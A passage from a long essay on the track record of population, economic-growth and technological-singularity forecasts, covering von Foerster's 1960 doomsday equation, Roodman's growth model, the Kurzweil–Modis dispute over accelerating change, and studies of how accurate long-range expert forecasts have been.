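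*Science* printed several letters about the article in 1961. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* calls the debate rich and at times petty. The demographer Ansley Coale was one of the critics. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality, while von Foerster's side added people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied in *Science* in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

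A demographer who assumes certain birth and death rates and works out the consequences can always say later that the rates turned out differently. The 1960 formula has no separate birth rate to revise, so it can be refuted more easily, which is a merit in a scientific claim. But the demographers kept births and deaths separate, which showed where a change would come from. The formula combines them in a single number that can only go up, so a fall in the birth rate can only appear as an error.

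The equation met one of the requirements for a working hypothesis, because data could show it was wrong long before 2026. Anyone who planned with it should have begun to doubt it when population growth slowed in the 1970s.

### Why the growth rate fell

The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, thinks nobody could ever have expected the model to work as a forecast. He explains in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that population grew so fast in recent centuries mainly because fewer people died, especially children. Child mortality cannot fall much further once it is low, and fertility has a biological limit. By 2017 the formula required the population to double in less than five years, which no birth rate could achieve.

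Ediev adds that people already had a peoplo-stat. In surveys almost everywhere, they say they want about two children. They did not need the threat of a doomsday tax, and nothing suggests that many of them had heard of the equation. So the warning does not seem to have prevented what it warned of.

Ediev still thinks the good fit may reflect a real feedback loop, in which larger populations produce more knowledge and technology, more people survive as a result, and the population grows further. If he is right, von Foerster and colleagues correctly explained the acceleration but wrongly assumed that the explanation would always apply.

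The economist Javier Birchenall of the University of California, Santa Barbara, made this the main point of an article in *Science* in 2026. According to the Tiroler Tageszeitung, he argued that the mathematics was sound and that the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless universal laws. He then made his own prediction in the style of 1960: if Japan's current natural decrease of 0.77% a year were a universal trend, the Earth would be empty on 5 May 3108. (At a steady 0.77%, about two million people would still be alive then, so the newspaper's account must leave out part of his calculation.) He meant to reassure people who now fear depopulation, because they too treat a birth rate as fixed. He also applied the warning to AI, writing that current rates of progress may be real and important without putting the world on an inevitable course towards endlessly accelerating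 growth.

Researchers met in Vienna on 12 and 13 November 2026 to mark the date. According to the programme, the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* would discuss both the value and the nonsense in attempts like von Foerster's, as well as "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". Population was to be a main theme, this time because it will soon peak.

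Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* reports that many participants were thinking about AI. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, worried less about self-improving machines than about AI worsening surveillance and inequality. Participants disagreed about what warnings of catastrophe achieve. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer led governments to act because they came with mounting evidence and a way to prevent the damage. Frightening predictions about AI may instead work as advertisements, since a technology that could cripple a country's infrastructure also sounds worth owning. The 1960 equation came with a remedy, but its evidence was a curve, and in the decades when the warning mattered most, nobody could tell from the population totals that growth was about to depart from that curve.

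### Machines in the place of people

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander connected the equation to AI in a Slate Star Codex essay, *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. The essay builds on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and Alexander labels it very speculative. It describes a feedback loop in which people have ideas, ideas produce more food, more food supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Each round is faster than the last.

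Alexander looks at economic output as well as population. For most of history the time in which the world economy doubled kept shrinking, along a line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. He says that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian economist would each have predicted about the same date. This is the Charlemagne hindcast again, with the same weakness. Around 1960 the doubling times stopped shrinking. Alexander's explanation is that richer people began to have fewer children, so wealth no longer turned into more inventors. (He also writes that population left von Foerster's curve in 1961, which is true of neither the totals nor the growth rate.)

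Industry had partly replaced people with machines, but "tractors can't invent things", so an economy could turn money into tractors, and tractors into more money, without speeding up research. If companies can spend money on AI systems that do research, more output would again mean more researchers, and hyperbolic growth could resume until it met some other bottleneck.

This loop depends on AI being able to replace human researchers, as Alexander explains in reply to a reader. AI that only makes them more productive would not be enough. If one AI system doubles a researcher's output, a second system will not triple it, and the number of human researchers still limits total research output.

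Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, reached a similar view through growth theory. His *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year for the world economy. He had to reconcile 150 years of steady growth in output per person in the leading economies with the acceleration of world output over the past 10,000 years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he explains that in the most plausible models each new idea is harder to find than the last, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. It is therefore unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. The same models allow acceleration if output can again produce more minds.

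Roodman finds the steadiness of growth harder to explain. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person grew by about 1.7% a year throughout. If population set the pace of invention as simply as the loop suggests, a fourfold fall in population growth should have slowed growth in output per person. Alexander answers that a growing share of the population works in research. That may be true, but it would mean that the supply of researchers has depended on education and budgets as well as births, and that the break around 1960 is less clean than his title suggests.

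### A random history that still explodes

Roodman wanted to know whether better statistics would still lead to infinity. He used gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019 instead of population, because he thought it better measured the capacity to innovate.

Roodman first shows that acceleration follows from fairly ordinary economics. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation each input gains 4 units instead of 1 and so triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output would rise 49-fold. This can happen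 even if ideas are getting harder to find. In the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow, labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth because economists assume it.

Roodman's own model makes the growth rate proportional to output raised to a power B, with random shocks at every moment. In the equation by von Foerster and colleagues, B is 1/k, or about 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Any B above zero is enough for output to reach infinity in finite time.

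He had hoped that the shocks would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable. When he simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, the shocks greatly affected the timing, but almost every history exploded eventually. One exploded before 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that no explosion would ever happen was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

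That small probability comes from the model, which Roodman also tested. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. In similar tests for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, and four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the percentiles would have been spread evenly. Instead, growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower than it predicted in recent decades.

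The years since then add a little evidence. In his plain account of the work, Roodman draws a simple curve that reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046, in 1990 dollars. It passes through roughly $130 trillion in 2026, about 80% more than the world produced in 2019. Actual growth of around 3% a year has made the world economy only about a quarter larger than it was in 2019. One slow decade would not refute a model with so wide a range, but population also left its curve by falling below it.

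The early data are also weak. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Since most people lived near subsistence until 1800, output before then mostly tracks population, so its agreement with von Foerster's curve provides little independent confirmation.

Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could move a long way in either direction, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he included natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause if growth does take off. Korotayev, who studies hyperbolic patterns in the history of life and society, reads similar curves in nearly the opposite way. He thinks the date of the infinity marks an inflection point, after which change will gradually slow down. He has been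 right about population so far, but the curve alone could not have shown which reading was better.

### One curve or several jumps

Hyperbolic models treat the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small deviations from one smooth curve, while the economist Robin Hanson treats them as changes from one kind of growth to another. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) distinguishes a slow mode, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, from a fast one, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Based on historical trends, he thought the fast mode might begin in about a century and a half.

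Two years later, in a paper that Roodman summarizes, Hanson described two million years of output as a sum of exponential curves. Each curve grows at a constant rate, and a faster one that started small eventually overtakes the slower ones. The main mode of growth shifted from hunting to farming and then to industry, each with a much shorter doubling time than the last. Hanson extended the pattern and suggested that another mode could appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. He had only two transitions to learn from, so the date and speed of a third are little more than guesses. A series of exponentials also never reaches infinity unless the jumps between them keep coming faster.

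In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that until the twentieth century the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy, and argued that the evidence doesn't support it well. Radiocarbon studies suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions, much as industry did later. Garfinkel found it hard to believe that one variable and a few constants could describe ten thousand years of such varied change. Of the alternatives, he thought it most likely that growth within each era varied irregularly below some rough upper limit.

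The two pictures support different expectations about AI. If growth has always accelerated with size, the steady growth since the middle of the twentieth century is the anomaly, and renewed acceleration would be a return to normal. If growth instead jumped a few times for particular reasons, the past shows no general tendency to accelerate, and anyone who expects AI to cause another jump must argue from what AI can do.

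In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any B above zero leads to a singularity. He also asked for an explicit model of the errors, because without one any curve "fits", since whatever it misses can be counted as error. Both points are fair, but Roodman's own tests had shown that the errors cluster, and he conceded that growth may be best seen as episodic. Another commenter, who preferred the smooth curve, agreed that the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up much before the industrial revolution.

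Holden Karnofsky used the feedback loop in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He responded to the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes. His best guess was that the past is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, and he was far from confident. That seems about right as a description of the curve, but so uncertain a fit is too weak to support a date.

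### Looking for the signs in advance

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (first circulated in 2015, published in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics should show if computing were about to cause explosive growth, rather than studying the distant past. The answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, computing makes up a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and total growth speeds up. If not, the parts of the economy that improve slowly hold back overall growth.

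If a takeoff were approaching, productivity growth should therefore be accelerating, capital should be receiving a rising share of income, and information technology should be making up a rising share of capital. Nordhaus found that some of the shares had moved in the predicted direction, but slowly, and that productivity growth had not accelerated. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

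His data end before the current generation of AI systems, so they are little evidence about the present. The tests are still useful because people can repeat them every year, and they can fail long before any final date. They also check the mechanism, whereas the 1960 formula described only its result.

Some of them could still give a late warning. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, one participant imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. At 1%, it would add about half a point, which is hard to tell from an ordinary good year. Growing from 1% to 10% would take roughly three to seven years, and for most of that time a statistician would notice the change only by measuring the automated sector separately.

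## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extends a curve of technological progress, whereas von Foerster and colleagues extended one of population and Roodman one of economic output. He holds that progress has been speeding up since life began, and that within decades it will be so fast that it breaks with all earlier human history. He calls this break the *singularity*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, points out that he considers it inevitable, not just likely. He repeatedly gives 2029 as the date for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

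### Adams and Vinge

In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output had doubled at regular intervals, and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. As Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he later applied the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

Adams got this date by assuming that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about 4, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years, the limit would come in about 2025. The rule cannot be a law of history, because its results depend on the unit of time. In months, the mechanical phase would last 3,600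 and the electrical phase 60, which is 5 years instead of 17.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued in 1983 that a singularity was certain, although the technical process behind it "cannot yet be predicted". He considered the process "not important". In a 1993 paper for NASA he gave three reasons to expect a singularity: technology keeps accelerating, machines smarter than people could design still smarter ones, and people who see the advantage of such machines will do anything to build them first. Szilard had also been surer of the outcome than of the date, but he knew of a physical mechanism. Vinge relied mainly on a trend in computer hardware and a claim about human motives, and competition to build such machines can speed up the work only if they can be built.

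### How a succession of S-curves makes an exponential

An *S-curve* rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that every single technology follows such a curve. He argues that their succession is exponential, for these reasons:

1. Engineers use the best products of one stage to build the next, so each stage goes faster.
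2. As a technology becomes more useful for its price, people invest more in improving it, which speeds it up further.
3. When one method has exhausted its potential, inventors replace it with another, and growth continues.

His main evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five methods in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth method to replace integrated circuits. He has said that there were at least twenty candidates, although it was not always possible to tell in advance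 which would succeed.

A succession of S-curves can also slow down. Suppose each method makes computing a thousand times cheaper before it reaches its limit. If each method lasts 20 years, performance for a given price doubles every two years. If they last 20, 40 and then 80 years, growth slows even though each method brings the same improvement. The law therefore holds only if replacements keep arriving on time, and Kurzweil's evidence for that was four replacements in one industry.

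He then extends the law from computing to all technology, and back through biological evolution. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. To get this figure, he applies to each whole decade the rate reached only at its end. Continuous doubling would give about 15,000 years. A more serious problem is that no one can measure "a year of progress". Engineers can measure calculations per second per $1,000, but there is no scale for comparing the transistor with writing or antibiotics.

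### Why early data fit both curves

The physicist Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, argues that the succession of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve and will level off too. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the most common S-curve, the *logistic*, in which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

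M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to the exponential Me^(a(t − t₀)). When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a proportion p/(1 − p). This gap is 1% when p is 1%, 15% when p is 13%, and 100% at the midpoint.

The table compares two projections for a hypothetical quantity that stands at 100 today and has been doubling every year. One is an exponential, and the other is an S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000.

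| Years from now | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 748 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,443 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 5,639 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 9,118 |

So far, the two curves have differed by at most about 1%, and few historical measurements are that accurate. Within ten years, one is eleven times the other. A forecaster cannot tell from the past data whether the ceiling is 10,000 or a million, or whether there is one at all.

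Kurzweil agrees that there is a ceiling. According to Fisher and Severini, he says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. Settling that requires evidence from outside the curve, such as the physics of computation. Kurzweil (2005) discusses the physical limits in *The Singularity Is Near* and calls the limit "virtually unlimited". Modis thinks computing power will stop growing at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure, mostly because people will not want more, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. This analogy provides no estimate of how much computing people will want.

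Modis also tries to estimate a trend's ceiling from its level when it begins to have a serious effect on society. He finds that American oil production, world population and Moore's law had each reached between 7% and 13% of their ceilings by then, so trends like these can grow at most fourteenfold afterwards. But he needs to know the ceiling to calculate the percentage, and for Moore's law he chose the ceiling himself, by requiring the curve to level off by the late 2020s.

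### Modis's ceilings

Modis has forecast several ceilings that can now be checked. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the number of internet users and concluded that use in the United States had already reached its limit, at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the current figure at about 92% and still rising. They note that he called the forecast notional and allowed that later data could change the curve. They also think that logistic curves suit quantities with a built-in maximum, such as a share of the population. Internet use has a maximum of 100%, but Modis's curve still levelled off about 20 points below the current figure.

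In 2012 Modis also wrote that growth in American output would slow progressively from 2013, but growth was faster over the next dozen years than over the previous dozen. His forecast for AIDS was more accurate. A curve fitted to data up to 1988 predicted that AIDS would account for at most 2.3% of all American deaths, and the share stopped rising near that level by 1995. AIDS deaths then fell as medication improved, a decline that Modis treats as a separate process.

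World population shows how much the ceiling depends on the period a forecaster chooses. When Modis fits an S-curve to recent data, population levels off at about 9 billion. When he fits one to data from the time of Christ to 2000, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. He gives an uncertainty of up to 75% for the larger figure, but it is almost 200 times the smaller one. He suggests that other S-curves could follow the present one before population reaches the higher ceiling, which is the same argument Kurzweil makes about technology.

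### Who chooses the milestones

Kurzweil and Modis based their opposite forecasts partly on the same list of events. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined lists of turning points since the Big Bang. In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he complains that the graphs in Kurzweil's first chapter use these data. Modis had fifteen lists, only twelve of them independent. He supplied the dates for one, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The lists gave 302 events in total, which Modis grouped into 28 milestones.

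Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all milestones are equally important, which makes the change inversely proportional to that time. His graph of accelerating change therefore depends only on the milestones' dates, and adding or removing a milestone alters it.

The most recent gaps between milestones matter most. In his list, modern physics comes 100 years before 2000, the transistor and nuclear energy 50 years before, and the internet 5 years before. The last two gaps are therefore 50 and 45 years, so acceleration seems to have almost stopped, which favours the S-curve. If the microprocessor of 1971 is added as a milestone, the gap after the transistor shrinks to 21 years and the change attributed to the transistor more than doubles, which is roughly the step an exponential requires.

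With the list unchanged, the exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinitely many by about 2022. An exponential in the number of milestones is hyperbolic in calendar years, like the equation of 1960. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In an update of his 2002 article, Modis reports that none of the milestones the exponential predicted appeared. Someone else might nominate the smartphone (2007), gene editing with CRISPR (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models, but no measurement shows whether these are as important as the wheel.

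More recently, Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, cut the list to 14 milestones and counted AI as the latest. He dated it to 2023, fourteen years later than the exponential had predicted and ten years earlier than his own S-curve had. His forecast for the next milestone moved from 2078 to around 2050. By his measure change has increased again, since the gap before AI was 28 years and the gap before the internet was 46. He had placed the peak rate of change in the mid-1990s and now places it between the internet and AI. He also moved fire from 230,000 years after *Homo sapiens* to 400,000 years before. Modis admits that the choice of milestones is subjective and calls the method a heuristic.

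The acceleration might come from the way people remember. Because older events fade from memory, people might list ten events from between a million and 100,000 years ago, ten from between 100,000 and 10,000, and so on. The gaps between events would then shrink steadily towards whatever year the list-makers live in. Modis raises this possibility himself, after someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, likewise asks whether such trends are predictive models or lines through arbitrarily chosen dots.

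The writer Kevin Kelly's critique on The Technium, "The Singularity Is Always Near", cited a version of Kurzweil's graph of milestones that the journalist Kevin Drum had extended. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid" because both axes of the graph are logarithmic. He said the graph shows only that there has been acceleration. If memory can produce the same pattern, the graph does not show even that, and Kurzweil's remaining evidence is the trends that engineers have measured, above all the price of computing.

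### Grading the predictions of 1999

In 1999 Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. The researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade both lists. They judged the 2009 predictions about half right, which Armstrong thought pretty good for a ten-year forecast.

For 2019 he divided the text into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned grades, 3,078 in all, and 24 of them graded every statement. About 12% of the grades were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false". On the scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the grades for a statement had an average standard deviation of 0.97. Grades spread evenly over the scale would have had a standard deviation of 1.4, so the graders agreed moderately well.

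The raters were unanimous on only five statements, and they called all five false. These concerned virtual presence, such as routine phone calls in three dimensions and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The statements they rated truest were that an underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would remain one despite near-unbreakable encryption. Because many of the 105 statements concern the same technology, they amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests.

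The volunteers were self-selected, and Kurzweil has graded his own record more generously. A comment under *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post on the 2009 results, explains part of the difference. Only charitable readers count vague predictions as true, and readers who misunderstand a prediction are more likely to grade it false. These problems could explain some of the "weakly false" grades, but they hardly apply to the five unanimous ones.

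Some readers wondered whether Kurzweil was right about the events but wrong about the dates. One gave a 15% chance that most of his predictions for 2019 would come true by 2029, which would mean his dates were ten years too early, and a 25% chance that they would by 2039, which would mean change came at half the speed he expected. Scores will rise in any case, because many of the predictions stay true once they come true. Two of them, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true in 2020 because of the pandemic rather than accelerating returns.

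Kurzweil's poor score on gadgets does not refute the law. His prediction that virtual reality would be popular by 2019 relied on the trend in computing, but also on guesses about optics, cost and what people would enjoy. Any of these guesses could be wrong even if computing improved as he expected. For the same reason, his successes are weak support for the law. The score does count against a claim he bases on the law, that most forecasters underestimate long-run change because they assume progress is linear. Kurzweil assumed it was exponential, yet his twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones, mostly because he expected too much.

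The price of computing is a more direct test. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a blog post, reports that by 2023 a thousand dollars should have bought about 10¹⁶ operations per second. According to Kurzweil's own data, it bought about a hundredth of that. At one doubling a year, that is six to seven years behind. This is a large miss for the best-measured part of the law, although AI can still advance through more spending on computing or better algorithms. Kurzweil also expected the route to AI to run through understanding the brain, and in 2006 he predicted that scientists would work out the principles of all its regions within about twenty years. They have not, and today's language models learn mainly from text.

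A company could use the price trend as a working hypothesis, because it can check the trend against new machines every year. The cosmic law is much harder to test, because a believer can answer any slowdown by pointing to the next method.

### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about transformative AI mainly because they hold different views of history and technological change, and much less because they disagree about the technology. They sort the participants into four groups:

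| Group | View | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society | Vinge, Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalists | It probably will, if trends continue and superintelligence is feasible | The philosopher Nick Bostrom |
| Weak sceptics | Long-range prediction is possible, but the others use the wrong model or rate | Modis |
| Strong sceptics | Long-range predictions are meaningless or not worth making | The philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

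Popper would belong in the last group, where Fisher and Severini also put John Searle and other philosophers who doubt that a machine could be intelligent at all. That view differs from Acemoglu's. He limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years and was sceptical of anything longer. This caution would still have been sensible if AI transformed society in year fifteen.

Fisher and Severini say that everyone in the debate must answer three questions, and that none of the answers can be proved scientifically. They overstate this, because data can settle parts of each question.

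Their first question is whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognize it. No experiment will convince someone who thinks only living things can be intelligent. But a machine that did most economic work would transform society whether or not Searle called it intelligent, and people can measure how much work it does. Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour will not do better than humans can also be tested, one task at a time.

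They next ask how long a period of history forecasters should use. Hindcasts from 1950, for example, could show whether curves fitted to long or short periods better predicted the following decades, but they could not show that the same choice is right for the next fifty years.

The last question is whether innovation will outpace its bottlenecks, keep up with them, or fall behind. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and take this as a sign of a possible slowdown. But output can still grow steadily if research effort doubles every 13 years. Whether AI can supply that effort is an empirical question that researchers can begin to answer without waiting for the end of the century.

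Data cannot show that a transformation is inevitable or which events belong on a list of milestones. Kurzweil and Modis rely heavily on such judgements, so Fisher and Severini are largely right about them, but less so about forecasters who name a quantity, a rate and a date.

They also warn that belief in AGI's inevitability may help bring it about, because if enough companies and governments think AGI is certain, each will race to build it first. Vinge counted this race among his reasons for certainty. It is a weak reason, since the race would end if governments and companies came to doubt the outcome or agreed to slow down.

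## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Kurzweil and Modis published their reasons, so readers can check them for mistakes. But most people who want to know when AI will transform society would rather ask someone who should know. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute questions experts and *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The medians from these surveys summarize what the respondents believe, and are evidence about AI only if such people can forecast decades ahead.

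### When to take an expert's word

People get much of their knowledge from others. A patient who cannot read an X-ray can know that her arm is broken because a radiologist told her. The radiologist has read thousands of X-rays and has often found out later whether her readings were correct.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used psychological research to list the tasks on which experts do well. Experts are good at repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and on which they get feedback, preferably at once, but bad at unique tasks without feedback. Predicting the date of human-level AI has nearly all the features of a task that experts do badly. Armstrong and Sotala thought the only clear point in its favour is that people expect some errors.

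They also distinguish *grind*, which takes labour and money, from *insight*, which takes a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since the nineteenth century. A date for AI therefore depends on how much insight is still needed, which researchers disagree about. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental discovery, 19% thought current methods are enough, and 26% thought they might be.

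These are reasons to expect poor forecasts, but only a record of past forecasts can show how poor they are.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Open Philanthropy makes grants that depend on events ten or more years away, so it wanted to know how accurate forecasts that far ahead have been. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old long-range forecasts to grade and found that he could learn little from them.

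Many long-range forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000, but the available sources disagreed, and one counted from age 15. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. When half of someone's predictions come true, that is good calibration if they were 50% sure of each prediction but terrible if they were 90% sure.

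Long-range forecasts would have been hard to learn from even if they had been clear and included probabilities. Without a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend, nobody can tell a skilful forecaster from one who chose easy questions. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the most prominent exercises never did. Few studies could show which methods made forecasts more accurate. He was also unsure how much he could learn about his own forecasts from those made by other people, on other subjects and with other methods.

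Nobody kept a usable record of how accurate most long-range forecasts were, so it is hard to support the usual claim that they have failed, or the claim that they have succeeded.

### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight technical experts rate each prediction. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the scale, which ran from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for "What were they thinking?" Predictions with an average rating of 2 or lower counted as accurate.

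About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. It gave its worst ratings to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. They followed it with 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they offered even odds, give or take a factor of five, or about 17% to 83%. They must therefore have thought the first hundred more than 83% likely, which counts against a charitable reading Muehlhauser considered, that they meant only that most of the items had a good chance. Someone who gave each of the hundred a 90% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.45, worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have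 scored by saying 50% every time.

Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, far better than the whole list. That accuracy may not carry over to forecasts of AGI, which nobody has yet built, because the best-rated predictions concerned computers, lasers and satellites, which already existed in 1967. Kahn and Wiener had to foresee that these technologies would become cheaper and more common.

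### Experts on whether, trends on when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of technology forecasts affected their accuracy. Only forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasters overestimated the time an innovation would take about as often as they underestimated it. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data.

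Fye and colleagues found that events predicted by experts were more likely to happen eventually, but that quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Experts have an advantage on the first measure that has little to do with foresight, since they can choose to predict things that colleagues have already begun to build. But if the finding about dates holds for AI, quantitative methods should date advances better than surveys of researchers do.

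*The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy article, quotes a harsher result from the same study, that long-term forecasts have "a worse success rate than a random guess". Muehlhauser did not find the study's random baseline convincing. A random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but the success rate of a random guess at an invention's date depends on the range of years it is drawn from and how close it must be to count as right.

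### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems when he questioned specialists in world politics in the 1980s and 1990s. He asked precise questions, had the forecasters answer with probabilities, and planned to score their answers. He once wrote that the accuracy of their predictions "declined toward chance five years out". The philosophy article suggests that this description of his data is too pessimistic, since accuracy stayed significantly above chance.

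A few of Tetlock's questions covered longer periods. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become a nuclear power. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters were experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group were experts on borders.

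The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate column shows the score of a hypothetical forecaster who gives every country the same probability, equal to the frequency with which the event happened. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so this baseline is hard to beat.

| Topic | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
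| | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

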